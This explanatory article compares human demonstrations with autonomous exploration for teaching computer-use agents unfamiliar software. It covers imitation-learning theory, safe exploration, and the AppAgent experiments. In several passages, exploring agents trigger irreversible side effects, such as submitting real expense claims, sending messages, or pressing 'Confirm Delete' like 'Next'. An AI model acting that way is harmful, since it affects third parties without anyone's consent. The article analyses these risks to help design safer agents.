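# Human demonstrations versus autonomous exploration for teaching agents new applications

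## How an agent learns an application it has not seen

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface, by reading the screen and clicking, typing and scrolling. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), a paper on timing errors in such agents, points out that they don't need a separate programming connection for every application because they use the same buttons and menus as people do. In principle, an agent can therefore work in any program, including one that was not in its training. It still has to learn how that program works, either from people's recorded demonstrations or published instructions, or by clicking through the program on its own. The choice affects how often the agent later finishes its tasks, how good its notes on the program are, and what it disturbs while it learns.

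### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, describes the basic cycle, which it calls the "agent loop". A user gives the model a goal, and the model responds with one or more actions, such as a left click at given pixel coordinates followed by typing. A separate program carries out these actions on a real or virtual desktop and returns the result, usually with a new screenshot. The model uses the result to choose further actions. The loop continues until the model responds without any actions or the number of rounds reaches a limit. OpenAI describes the same cycle for its own models, which can also write short scripts to move the mouse and press keys.

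Many agents also receive the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen controls and their names and roles. Operating systems and browsers provide it for assistive software such as screen readers. A small paperclip icon may appear there under the name "Attach receipt". How much the tree contains depends on the application's developers, and some leave it nearly empty.

The loop can fail in ways that affect learning. Anthropic warns that its model sometimes continues as if an action had worked, without checking. The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click, so an action chosen for the old screen lands on a new one. An agent that misjudges what its click did will probably also record something false about the button.

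### What the agent lacks

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI Knowledge Bench*, looked at common failures and sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. Interface knowledge covers what a control is for, what the layout means (for example, which of two city boxes on a flight form is the departure) and what state the program is in. Interaction knowledge covers which gesture a control needs and what that gesture will do. Procedure knowledge covers the order of the steps and how to tell that the task is complete.

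Some of what an agent learns in one application carries over to the next, but much does not. Icons can mean different things in different applications, and two screens that look almost the same may differ in permissions or modes, a problem that *ScreenSearch* (2026) takes as its starting point.

An agent also has to learn the organisation's own rules. *Work2Skill* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "submit my reimbursement" without saying which internal portal to use, which receipts to attach or what to check before sending. The agent may not find these details anywhere in the software.

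The agent may also not know which buttons trigger actions that can't be undone. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) uses the term "irreversibility blindness" for when an agent treats "Confirm Delete" just like "Next".

A hypothetical expense application illustrates all of these gaps. An employee enters a date, an amount and a category, and attaches a receipt. The form has two buttons at the bottom, identical in size and colour. "Preview" displays the finished claim without changing anything, while "Submit" sends it to the employee's manager, who is notified by e-mail. The company also requires taxi fares to be filed under "Client travel", with the client's name in the comment field, but this rule doesn't appear anywhere in the application.

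### Learning first, working afterwards

A common scheme has two phases, exploration and deployment. *AppAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an early smartphone system that uses this scheme, can learn from either human demonstration or self-directed exploration. During the exploration phase, the system compiles a document about the application's controls. During deployment, the agent chooses each action using a current screenshot and the notes on the controls on that page.

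Such notes are app documentation, meaning any text about an application's controls and procedures that the agent consults while working, whoever wrote it. Newer systems often save it in skill files. Each skill file covers one kind of task in a standard text format (SKILL.md), and the agent loads it when needed. To measure how much the notes help, researchers compare the agent with a no-documentation baseline, which is the same agent doing the same tasks without any app documentation.

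The phases are not always clearly separate. In *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish static knowledge, which a system gathers in advance, from dynamic knowledge, which it keeps revising as it works.

### Where the knowledge comes from

A demonstration is a record of a person carrying out a task in the application, as video, screenshots, logged actions or a mix of these. The recorder in *Work2Skill* puts screen video, mouse and keyboard events and (where available) the accessibility tree on one timeline, because the agent needs to know what the person clicked, and coordinates give only the location. A model then goes through the record, returns to particular frames when a step is unclear, and writes a skill file. The model is instructed to replace details specific to the recorded case with general descriptions, and to keep the rules, the order of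 steps, the stopping points and the final checks. OpenAI and Anthropic both include this kind of recording feature in their products.

Suppose an employee records the steps of filing a taxi claim in the expense application. The agent sees the category, the client's name in the comment field, and a click on Preview before the click on Submit. It can learn the company's rule from these, but it can't tell from one recording whether "Client travel" is for taxis or for everything, or whether Preview is compulsory or just this employee's habit. The e-mail to the manager arrives on someone else's screen, so the recording doesn't show it unless the application displays a message or the employee mentions it aloud. The recording also doesn't show what the unused buttons do. Making the recording submits a real claim, but the employee wanted to submit it anyway.

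Tutorials are instructions or videos published for human learners. In *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026) retrieve the parts of a manual relevant to the task and have a planner turn them into explicit steps. Video takes more work because presenters digress and their clicks are mostly implicit. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) describes a system that searches for videos, filters them, reduces them to short demonstrations and infers the clicks from changes on the screen.

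The expense application's manual would probably explain that Submit notifies the manager, which the recording leaves out. It could not contain the taxi rule, because the vendor doesn't know it. It may also be out of date. *VISUALSKILL* (2026), which uses the manuals of the office suite LibreOffice, notes that their screenshots can show older versions of the software and that some topics have no section.

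In autonomous exploration, the agent tries to find out what an application's controls do by operating it without human guidance. This exploration can be task-directed or exhaustive.

Task-directed exploration starts from a practice task. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the agent tries to complete the task, compares the screenshots from before and after each action, and writes down what the control it used seems to do. If it meets the same control again, it revises the note. It backs out of pages that look irrelevant, such as advertisements, and stops when the task is complete. A person or a model can supply the practice tasks. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) starts with random clicking, then has a model use the resulting screenshots to invent goals that a real user might have.

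With the practice task "claim an $18 taxi fare", the agent would learn how to fill in the form and attach a file. If it tries Preview, it learns that the button is harmless. But to finish the task it has to press Submit, which notifies the manager of a taxi ride that never took place. An operator can tell the agent to stop before submitting, but then its notes on Submit are based only on the button's label.

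Exhaustive exploration aims to try everything in an application. *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a depth-first search. The agent lists the visible controls, follows one as far as it leads, and then returns for the next. Before each new branch, it restarts the environment and replays the stored actions that lead to the right screen. A separate module classifies the result as an intermediate step, a finished function or an error. Finished functions are added to the agent's set of skills. Failures that persist after several attempts are added too, so that the agent can give up early on similar tasks.

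In the expense application, this search would turn up functions that no employee thought to demonstrate, such as a way to duplicate last month's claim, but it would not teach the agent the taxi rule. It would also press Submit repeatedly. If the page after Submit has three links, the agent presses Submit once to reach the page and again each time it replays the path to try a link, so on a live account the manager receives four claims. In a desktop program such as LibreOffice or the image editor GIMP, both of which Liu and colleagues include, replaying has little downside besides the time it takes.

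Developers can combine sources. *VISUALSKILL* starts with the manual, then uses an explorer that divides the visible interface into eight regions and reaches controls the manual omits. *GURU* (2026) draws on documents, videos and exploration for the scientific visualisation program ParaView. It records the requested goal alongside each attempt and does not count an attempt as successful just because it ran without an error.

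### Text and trained-in knowledge

Whatever the source, the knowledge can end up in two quite different places. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) expresses the difference through the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions:

π_θ(a | o, c)

This is the probability of an action *a*, given what the agent observes (*o*) and the text in its context (*c*). The subscript θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Reading a skill file changes only *c*, while training on recordings or on the agent's own attempts changes θ, so the agent can then work without the file.

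A person can open a skill file, correct a wrong line about the Submit button, and use the same file with a different model. Knowledge stored in a model's weights can't be edited line by line, and changing the weights requires access that customers of commercial models often don't have. The drawback of skill files is that the agent must load the right one at the right moment and then follow it.

For this reason, a study of one kind does not settle questions about the other. *ReTTT* (2026) compared the two directly, though in a simulated household rather than in software with a graphical interface. The same procedure for extracting experience produced gains of different sizes depending on whether the model read the result as text or trained on it. Some systems mix the two. Yoon and colleagues use manuals both to guide the agent as it works and as a source of training material. Liu and colleagues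 keep a set of skills that the agent can consult, but they also train a small model on those skills to write plans. When a mixed system improves on its baseline, the documentation may account for only part of the gain.

### Three measures

The success rate is the share of test tasks that the agent completes in full, and differences between rates are in percentage points (a rise from 40% to 50% is ten points). Judging completion is harder than it sounds. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ask "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" and score the quality of the agent's steps separately. An agent that finds the right product but cannot log in because it has no password can get full marks for its steps, but the success rate counts the task as a failure.

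Documentation quality depends on whether the notes are true, cover the controls and steps that the tasks need, and fit the current version of the application. A success rate can miss errors in the notes. For example, an agent with the note "Submit: saves the claim" would pass every test that asks it to file a claim. The mistake would show only when a user asked the agent to save a draft and it submitted the claim instead.

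A side effect is a change to data, settings or accounts, or an effect on other people, that the task did not call for. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys a warranty when the user wanted only the product. Side effects can also happen while an agent is learning. If the agent submits a claim only for practice, the manager's notification is a side effect even if the practice task was to submit it, because nobody needs the claim.

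Software cannot easily tell in advance which clicks will have lasting effects. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) separates temporary state, such as scroll position or an open menu, from persistent state, such as records on a server. Before a click, the system goes by the control's type and label. After the click, it inspects the network traffic and treats a request that normally sends or changes data as a strong sign of a lasting effect. Even this check could be wrong on the expense application. If Preview sends the form to the server to lay out the page, its traffic may look much like Submit's.

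An irreversible action is one the agent cannot undo from within the application, such as sending a message or making a payment. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent's own permissions must be enough to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A "Withdraw claim" button might satisfy the first two conditions for Submit, but the third fails once the manager has read the e-mail, so Submit is irreversible under this definition. *Task-State Governance* (2026) is more lenient, with a middle category for actions that a second action can compensate for, as when a message cancels an earlier notification.

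A reset returns the application and its data to a known earlier state. In *TClone*, Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a snapshot of a whole desktop, lets an agent try things in a copy, and discards the copy if the attempt goes badly. They treat sent messages and submitted forms as external effects that need their own controls, since rolling back the desktop does not recall an email. In a web application, the claim would also survive the rollback, because it is stored on the vendor's server. To explore Submit safely, the agent would need a test copy of the application that does not send claims to a real manager.

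## What learning theory says about imitation and exploration

Well before anyone built a computer-use agent, researchers in robotics and game playing proved theorems about the choice between copying a teacher and trying things out. These theorems hold for any system that meets their assumptions. Business software usually violates at least one assumption, and how useful the theorems remain depends on which one.

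Nearly all of this work models the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some state (for software, whatever the program is displaying and storing), takes an action, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on that state and action. Each step brings a reward or penalty, and the number of steps is the task's horizon, T. The learner is a policy that training adjusts. An agent that only reads a skill file fits the theory less well, because it can fall back on general knowledge when it reaches a screen the file doesn't cover.

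### Copying the demonstrator

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary prediction, training the learner to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. Ordinary prediction assumes that test cases come from the same source as training cases, but here the learner's own actions determine which states come next. Suppose an agent cloned from recordings of people filing taxi claims opens an old claim instead of a blank form. No recorded step starts from that screen, so the agent's next click is closer to a guess, and a bad guess takes it further from anything in the recordings.

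Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Let ε be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If J(π) is the clone's expected total cost and J(π*) the expert's, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

One factor of T arises because the agent can err at any of T steps, so the probability of leaving the expert's path is at most Tε. The other arises because every step after that may incur the maximum cost of 1. With twenty steps and an error rate of 2%, the bound allows 8 units of extra cost out of a possible 20. If each error affected only its own step, the bound would be 0.4. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online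 Learning* that the cost does grow quadratically on some problems.

Success rates follow a slightly different pattern, because a task fails after one fatal error, no matter how many more follow. Suppose an expense claim takes twenty steps, any wrong step ruins it, and errors are independent. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes about 67% of its claims (0.98²⁰). At 95% per step, it completes about 36%.

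The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because each prediction changes the inputs to the next, which is where Ross and colleagues' argument starts. An agent that has mistaken one form for another may get ten clicks in a row wrong but ruin only one claim. With the same 98% average per step, the success rate would rise to 98% if the errors were concentrated in as few claims as possible, and fall to 60% if no two occurred in the same claim. Agents can also repair mistakes. One that caught and reversed half of its errors would complete about 82% of its claims (0.99²⁰). The calculation that assumes independence shows how fast small error rates add up, but it is a poor forecast of any particular agent's success rate.

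Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy, which brings the expert back after the first round of training. The learner runs its current policy, the expert labels each state the policy reaches with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the labels so far. After several rounds, the learner keeps the policy that does best in validation. The training data then include the screens that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

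With DAgger, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's is roughly uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the gap if the expert takes over immediately, and ε is now the error rate on the states the learner itself visits. If an employee can get back from the wrong page with one click, u is small and the gap grows only linearly with the horizon T. If nobody can repair the mistake, u may be as large as T, and the advantage over plain cloning disappears. In its simplest form, DAgger also carries out the learner's action even when the expert would have chosen another, so the employee can label a click on Submit as wrong only after the e-mail has reached the manager.

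For years the usual lesson from the quadratic bound was that pure imitation copes badly with long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is too pessimistic. They train the clone with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models already train in this way. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the clone's reward falls short of the expert's by at most

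8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward that a task can bring, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of recordings. The bound depends on the horizon T only through R. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, R is 1 and the bound does not grow with task length. If every step earns a reward of 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T.

The proof works because Foster and colleagues count the runs in which the clone and the expert disagree at least once. Both pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the count is the same whether it uses the clone's states or the expert's, and the second factor of T does not appear. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, clones did no worse as the runs got longer. This is compatible with the 67% and 36% above because those figures assume a fixed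 error per step, while longer recordings can lower that error by providing more steps to learn from.

The bound requires that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly and that the same policy, or at least the same parameters, is used at every step. Without this sharing, the quadratic growth can return and DAgger regains its advantage. Office workers would also fit the other assumptions poorly. They fill in the same form in different orders, and for experts who vary like this, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only with the square root of n. They also type a client's name from memory, which no policy that sees only the screen could match.

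The number of recordings is probably the larger obstacle. With 1,000 candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and R = 1, the bound drops below 1 only at 85 recordings and reaches 0.1 at about 850. An employee who records one taxi claim therefore gets no guarantee.

### What a demonstration can replace

A clone learns what the demonstrator did, but it doesn't model how the application responds. A learner that builds such a model, usually by exploring, can plan its own route. Abbeel and Ng (2005), who worked on autonomous helicopters, asked in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* how much exploration is still necessary after a teacher has demonstrated the task. The leading algorithms of the time, the E³ family, steer a system towards states that they model badly, which may well crash a helicopter. Human exploration can be reckless too. The team's first crash happened when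 a pilot moved the control sticks through their extremes to find the helicopter's limits, and the rotor head disintegrated in mid-air.

The algorithm assumes that the learner knows the possible states and actions, the horizon, the distribution of starting states and the reward, but not what its actions do. It first records teacher demonstrations and fits a model of the system to them. It then computes a near-optimal policy for that model and runs it on the real system. If the policy performs about as well as the teacher, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the data from the failed trials to its existing data, refits the model and tries again.

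Abbeel and Ng prove that, with high probability, this procedure ends with a policy at most α worse than the teacher's, for any margin α the user chooses. The number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Enough demonstrations make the model accurate along the teacher's route, so any policy the algorithm picks looks at least as good in the model as the teacher's. If that policy does much worse in reality, it must have passed through states that the model gets wrong, and the failed run supplies data on those states. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model has no serious errors left.

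So demonstrations remove the need for explicit exploration, meaning actions taken just to see what happens. In every trial, the learner makes its best current attempt at the task. In the expense application, such an agent would press the button that duplicates last month's claim only if its model predicted that this would help. The demonstrations don't have to be good, as long as they reach the useful parts of the application.

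However, the agent still discovers its mistakes by running wrong policies on the real system, and the proof limits how many times they fail but not how much harm each failure does. The agent must also measure its reward, which for software means knowing whether it completed the task. For a toy application with ten screens, ten actions and ten steps, and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives a worst-case number of more than 10¹⁵ demonstrations. That many would be sufficient and surely far more than necessary, but the result again doesn't help someone with one recording.

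Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, take up the case where demonstrations are scarce. Their learner doesn't know the reward, so it tries to do as well as the expert under every cost function in a given set. They also count its performance while it is learning, through regret: the total by which it does worse than the expert over K attempts. Their algorithm explores deliberately, with a bonus for actions whose effects are still uncertain. With high probability its regret is at most of the order of

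√(H⁴S²AK) + K · √(H³SA/N)

for S states, A actions, N expert demonstrations and horizon H. Divided by K, the first term shrinks as the agent practises. The second stays where it is, however long the agent practises, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. In software terms, exploration can teach the agent where the buttons lead, but it can't make up for missing evidence of what the expert was trying to do, including rules like the one on taxi fares.

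In reply to Abbeel and Ng, Shani and colleagues accept that exploration is unnecessary when demonstrations are plentiful, but argue that the 2005 guarantee holds only in that case. With few demonstrations, the model is unreliable even in states the expert might visit. They tested their algorithm in a small simulated environment, averaging 400 runs for each number of demonstrations. Its regret was consistently lower with the exploration bonus than without it, even when they used the demonstrations to initialise its model.

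The two papers' results therefore conflict less than their titles might suggest, and a single walkthrough is clearly a case of scarce demonstrations. But in both papers the learner can start each attempt afresh. With a live expense account, it can't do that once the bonus for uncertain actions has led it to click Submit.

### Mistakes that last

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example of why exploration can be unsafe. In one environment, action *a* earns a reward of 1 each round, while action *b* leads to what Kosoy calls a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so any rule it follows will do badly in at least one of the two.

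Ordinary guarantees avoid the problem of traps by assumption. Some assume that the environment has no traps, and others assume that the learner is reset after every episode. Still others compare the learner with the best policy from its current state, so a learner already in a trap counts as doing well. Kosoy notes that an algorithm with this last kind of guarantee for a broad enough class of environments eventually enters every trap it encounters.

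*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general version for agents that are certain to approach optimal behaviour in any computable environment. Such an agent must keep trying everything to be sure that no better option remains. Unless near-maximal reward is available forever, any given event will then, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The proof covers agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. A language model can predict fairly well what "Delete" does before trying it, so there is reason to hope that it can avoid the worst outcomes, but no guarantee.

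A learner without such knowledge has to reach a bad state before it can label it as bad, as García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, observe. Suppose the expense application has 200 controls, of which 3 are irreversible, and an agent clicks 50 different ones at random. The chance that it misses all three is

(150 × 149 × 148) / (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 0.42

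so it hits at least one with a probability of about 58%. With 100 controls the figure is about 88%, and an agent that tries all 200 is certain to hit all three.

Language models don't click at random. If the labels reveal two of the three dangerous controls and the agent skips those, 50 random clicks among the remaining 198 have about a 25% chance of hitting the third. But reading the labels can also raise the risk. An agent practising filing a claim will go straight to Submit and may press it after trying only five other controls, though the application may refuse to submit an empty form. The 58% mainly illustrates that a small share of dangerous controls doesn't make broad exploration safe.

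García and Fernández use demonstrations to identify safe states. Their algorithm first imitates a safe but mediocre controller, then adds small random variations to its actions. When it reaches a state too far from any in its memory, the original controller takes over and steers back to familiar ones. This suits flying helicopters and parking cars, where a slightly different movement usually has a slightly different effect. On a screen, however, a small shift can move a click from Preview to Submit. Workflow-guided exploration fits software better. It uses demonstrations to limit which kinds of action the agent tries at each step.

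### Asking before acting

An agent can also avoid traps by consulting a person when it is in doubt. In Kosoy's scheme, the agent keeps a set of hypotheses about how the environment works and how its advisor behaves. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it hasn't ruled out implies that the advisor would never take that action. If so, it lets the advisor act instead and watches. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of picking the best action, but needn't otherwise be good at the task. The agent can end up doing better than the advisor. When the planning horizon grows sixteenfold, the bound on the number of handovers only doubles, while the bound on total regret grows eightfold. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

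Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, without further assumptions, an agent that can ask a mentor for help either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. They also show that the rate of asking and the total added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor both go to zero as the time horizon grows, provided that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that would be learnable if there were no danger and that advice for one situation carries over to similar ones.

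*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to doing the task well, with infinitely many states and no resets. The agent compares its situation with earlier ones in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor what to do and does that. Unlike DAgger, it gets the answer before it acts. Over time, its average performance approaches the mentor's and it asks less often.

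How quickly the questions become rarer depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The bound on questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for 10,000 steps is about 1,000 questions in one dimension and about 6,600 in ten. A screenshot has far more than ten dimensions, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

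It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. Suppose an employee approves Submit in a test copy of the expense application, which differs from the live one only by a thin banner. An agent that compares pixels would treat the live form as familiar and submit without asking. The theory allows any measure that counts the banner as a large difference, but someone has to supply a way to detect the banner. The agent is also limited by what its mentor knows. An employee who has never used the duplicate function can't say whether it is safe, and an agent that aims only to match this employee has no reason to find out.

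The agent that Plaut and colleagues study starts with no data, so it has to cover the whole space of situations with questions. They suggest that data collected beforehand would remove that need and could considerably reduce the number of questions. With a recording of the taxi claim, the agent could treat the employee's route as familiar and save its questions for screens and buttons outside it.

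## Experiments that compare demonstration and exploration directly

Few researchers have taught the same agent both ways and then tested it on the same tasks. The clearest case is still AppAgent, a smartphone system that Zhang and colleagues built at Tencent in 2023. Its model, GPT-4, is several generations old, so the results are mostly of historical interest. GPT-4 completed one task out of 45 when it had to give raw screen coordinates for its taps, whereas current agents routinely click by coordinates.

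### AppAgent's two ways of learning

AppAgent writes the same kind of notes on individual controls whether it explores an app or watches a demonstration. When exploring, the agent picks its own actions while it works on a practice task, for at most 40 steps. In a demonstration, a person uses the app while the agent watches and takes notes only on the elements and actions that the person uses. Zhang and colleagues expected demonstrations to be more efficient because the agent never visits irrelevant pages.

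AppAgent's notes are arranged by control, so it doesn't follow a demonstration as a procedure. In the expense application, a recording would give it notes on the category menu, Preview and Submit, but no obvious place to put the rule on taxi fares. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a person or the agent is better at choosing what to press, and it may underestimate what a demonstration can teach.

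The benchmark had 50 tasks in ten apps. Zhang and colleagues excluded the image editor Lightroom from the success rates because it was often unclear whether an edit was finished. That left 45 tasks in nine apps: Google Maps, Twitter, Telegram, YouTube, Spotify, Yelp, Gmail, Temu and Clock. The agent could take up to ten steps per task. It tried the tasks without documentation, with notes from each learning mode, and with a document written by people. Each percentage the paper gives for a success rate corresponds to a whole number of tasks.

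| Documentation | Success rate | Tasks completed (of 45) | Reward score | Steps per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 22 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Autonomous exploration | 73.3% | 33 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Watching demonstrations | 84.4% | 38 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Written by hand | 95.6% | 43 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

### A gap of five tasks

Demonstrations beat exploration by five tasks, or 11.1 points. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

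√(0.733 × 0.267 / 45 + 0.844 × 0.156 / 45) ≈ 0.085

and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −6 to +28 points. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of this size.

The samples weren't independent, though, because the agent attempted the same 45 tasks each time. McNemar's test, the usual test for such data, uses only the tasks that the agent completed with one method but not the other. Zhang and colleagues don't report results task by task, but their totals limit the possible p-values. If the agent with demonstration notes completed every task that it completed after exploration, plus five more, the exact p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equally good, would be 0.06. If it completed twelve tasks that it had failed after exploration, but failed seven that it had completed, the p-value would be 0.36. Every other possible overlap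 gives a p-value between these two, so the difference can't be significant at the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The same calculation gives stronger evidence of a difference in some of the other comparisons. Demonstrations beat the no-documentation baseline by 16 tasks, with a p-value of at most about 0.005 whatever the overlap. Exploration beat it by 11 tasks, with a p-value between 0.001 and 0.09 depending on the overlap. So demonstrations almost certainly helped and exploration very probably did, but it is uncertain which helped more. Even this slightly overstates the evidence, because tasks in the same app share a document and one bad note can make several of them fail.

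Exploration did better than demonstrations on the paper's other two measures. The reward score is higher the closer the agent's final page is to the goal, so even a failed task can earn some credit. Exploration scored 5.1 and demonstrations 4.7. Exploration may have scored higher because it had produced notes on pages away from the shortest route, which left the agent less lost when it went wrong. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't break the scores down.

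The agent also needed fewer steps after exploration, averaging 4.4 against 5.1 after demonstrations. These averages cover only completed tasks, and the agent completed five more after demonstrations. If those five were long tasks, they could raise the average without any loss of efficiency. But if the other 33 tasks took an average of 4.4 steps in both cases, the extra five would need about 9.7 steps each, almost the limit of ten. The agent was therefore probably also a bit slower after demonstrations on some of the tasks it completed in both cases.

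Zhang and colleagues did not test exploration in Lightroom, so their results there can't show how it compares with demonstration. They gave the agent five flawed photographs, told it to fix each one until it looked good, and asked people to rank the results. The average rank (lower is better) was 2.30 without documentation, 1.95 with notes from demonstrations and 1.75 with the hand-written document. The agent used an average of 2.4 editing tools without documentation, 5.8 with demonstration notes and 4.0 with the hand-written document, so using more tools evidently didn't always produce a better picture.

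The published tables don't include counts of side effects. Sending or posting something is a natural practice task in Gmail, Telegram or Twitter, so the exploring agent may well have sent real messages unless someone had set up test accounts. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many demonstrations they recorded, how long these took, or whether the demonstrated tasks reappeared in the test.

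### The second version

*AppAgent v2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with a redesigned agent that can recognise text and icons directly from the screenshot when Android's own list of elements is incomplete. During exploration, the agent checks after each action whether the action served the task. If not, it goes back and adds the action to a list of useless ones. Li and colleagues also kept a "manual exploration" mode, in which GPT-4 compares screenshots from before and after a person's actions, because the agent sometimes misjudged unfamiliar elements when it explored alone.

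On the AppAgent benchmark, Li and colleagues' new agent reached 84.4% after its own exploration and 93.3% with documents from manual exploration. These percentages are consistent with 38 and 42 of 45 tasks. The four-task difference has a 95% interval of about −4 to +22 points, and the exact paired p-value is between 0.13 and 0.34, depending on how many tasks the agent completed in both conditions. Li and colleagues write that they obtained the higher figure after "integrating" the manual documents, which could mean that the documents replaced the agent's own notes or supplemented them. If they supplemented them, the result would show the value of using both methods.

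An average of the two experiments, weighted by precision, gives human demonstrations an advantage of about 10 points, with an interval from just below zero to 20. The real uncertainty is larger because both teams used the same benchmark and very similar systems. Demonstrations still seem to have helped these agents more than exploration did, although the advantage may have been small.

Redesigning the agent affected its score about as much as the choice between demonstrations and exploration. The second version scored exactly the same after exploration as the first had after demonstrations. Someone who compared only those two results would have wrongly concluded that the teaching method made no difference.

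GPT-4's training data probably included a good deal about these apps, which also complicates the comparison. The second version completed every instruction without any documentation on a different benchmark, Mobile-Eval, which covers apps such as Gmail, Chrome and YouTube. When an agent already completes every task, no teaching method can improve its success rate. A company's internal expense application would be a harder and more useful test, because the training data can't have included it.

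The second version does have a safety check. When the next steps involve a password, a payment or other private information, the agent hands the phone back to the user. But Li and colleagues describe this check only for deployment, not for exploration, when the agent knows less about what the buttons do.

### Demonstrations that narrow the search

An agent can also use demonstrations to decide where to explore. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) trains a small neural network that starts with no knowledge of the web and learns by trial and error. The agent earns +1 if it completes the task and −1 if it doesn't. On a page with dozens of elements, it may never complete the task by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from.

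For most of the experiments, crowdworkers recorded ten demonstrations per task on small simulated web pages. For each recorded action, a program lists general descriptions that fit it. If the person clicked on an email from Bob, the list might include "click an element near the text 'Bob'" and "click any element of this type". A sequence of such descriptions, one per step, is a workflow. To explore, the agent first picks a demonstration *d* with a similar goal. At step *t* it picks a description *z* and then clicks or types at random within the set *z(s)* of actions that match it on the current page *s*. The probability of a particular action *a* is therefore

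P(a | s, d, t) = Σ π(z | d, t) / |z(s)|

where the sum runs over all descriptions that *a* matches. The agent learns the probabilities π from its rewards. It comes to avoid descriptions that are too specific to carry over to a new email and those so broad that they allow almost anything.

Suppose a task needs four correct clicks in order and the page always offers 50 elements. Random clicking will succeed about once in 6.25 million attempts (50⁴). If a workflow narrows each step to five elements, random clicking among them will succeed about once in 625 attempts (5⁴).

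The neural network trains on the stored successful attempts and on its own further attempts. It never trains directly on the demonstrations, which makes it less likely to memorise their details. Across the eleven tasks for which the paper gives detailed results, following workflows alone succeeded about 25% of the time on average, because workflows don't take into account how the page looks. The neural network averaged 80% on the same tasks.

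Liu, Guu and colleagues compared workflow-guided exploration with behaviour cloning followed by unrestricted trial and error, again using ten demonstrations and the same network. That combination averaged 37%. A typical mistake was pressing Submit before ticking all the required boxes. Every demonstration includes a click on Submit, while the boxes vary, so a network that copies people learns the Submit click most strongly. On several of the hardest tasks, workflow-guided exploration did better with ten demonstrations than cloning did with 1,000.

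The experiment didn't test the same network without demonstrations, so it doesn't measure how much they add to pure exploration. The closest evidence comes from a copy of the Alaska Airlines flight search form, which has over 200 elements and needs at least eleven actions. Liu, Guu and colleagues estimated that a random agent would have less than a 10⁻²⁰ chance of earning any positive reward there. On a version with only round trips, their agent earned an average reward of 0.97 with one demonstration, while an earlier system with a different network had reached 0.57 with around 80. On a harder version with more fields, their agent averaged 0.86 with ten demonstrations. These rewards give partial credit for correct fields, so they aren't success rates.

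A language model doesn't begin with random clicks, so current agents have far less to gain from a narrower search. Letting a person set the route and the agent work out the details may still be useful, but it requires many failed attempts. For the airline form, the researchers replaced the server with a stand-in program, so none of the agent's failures reached the airline.

### Exploration as a source of training data

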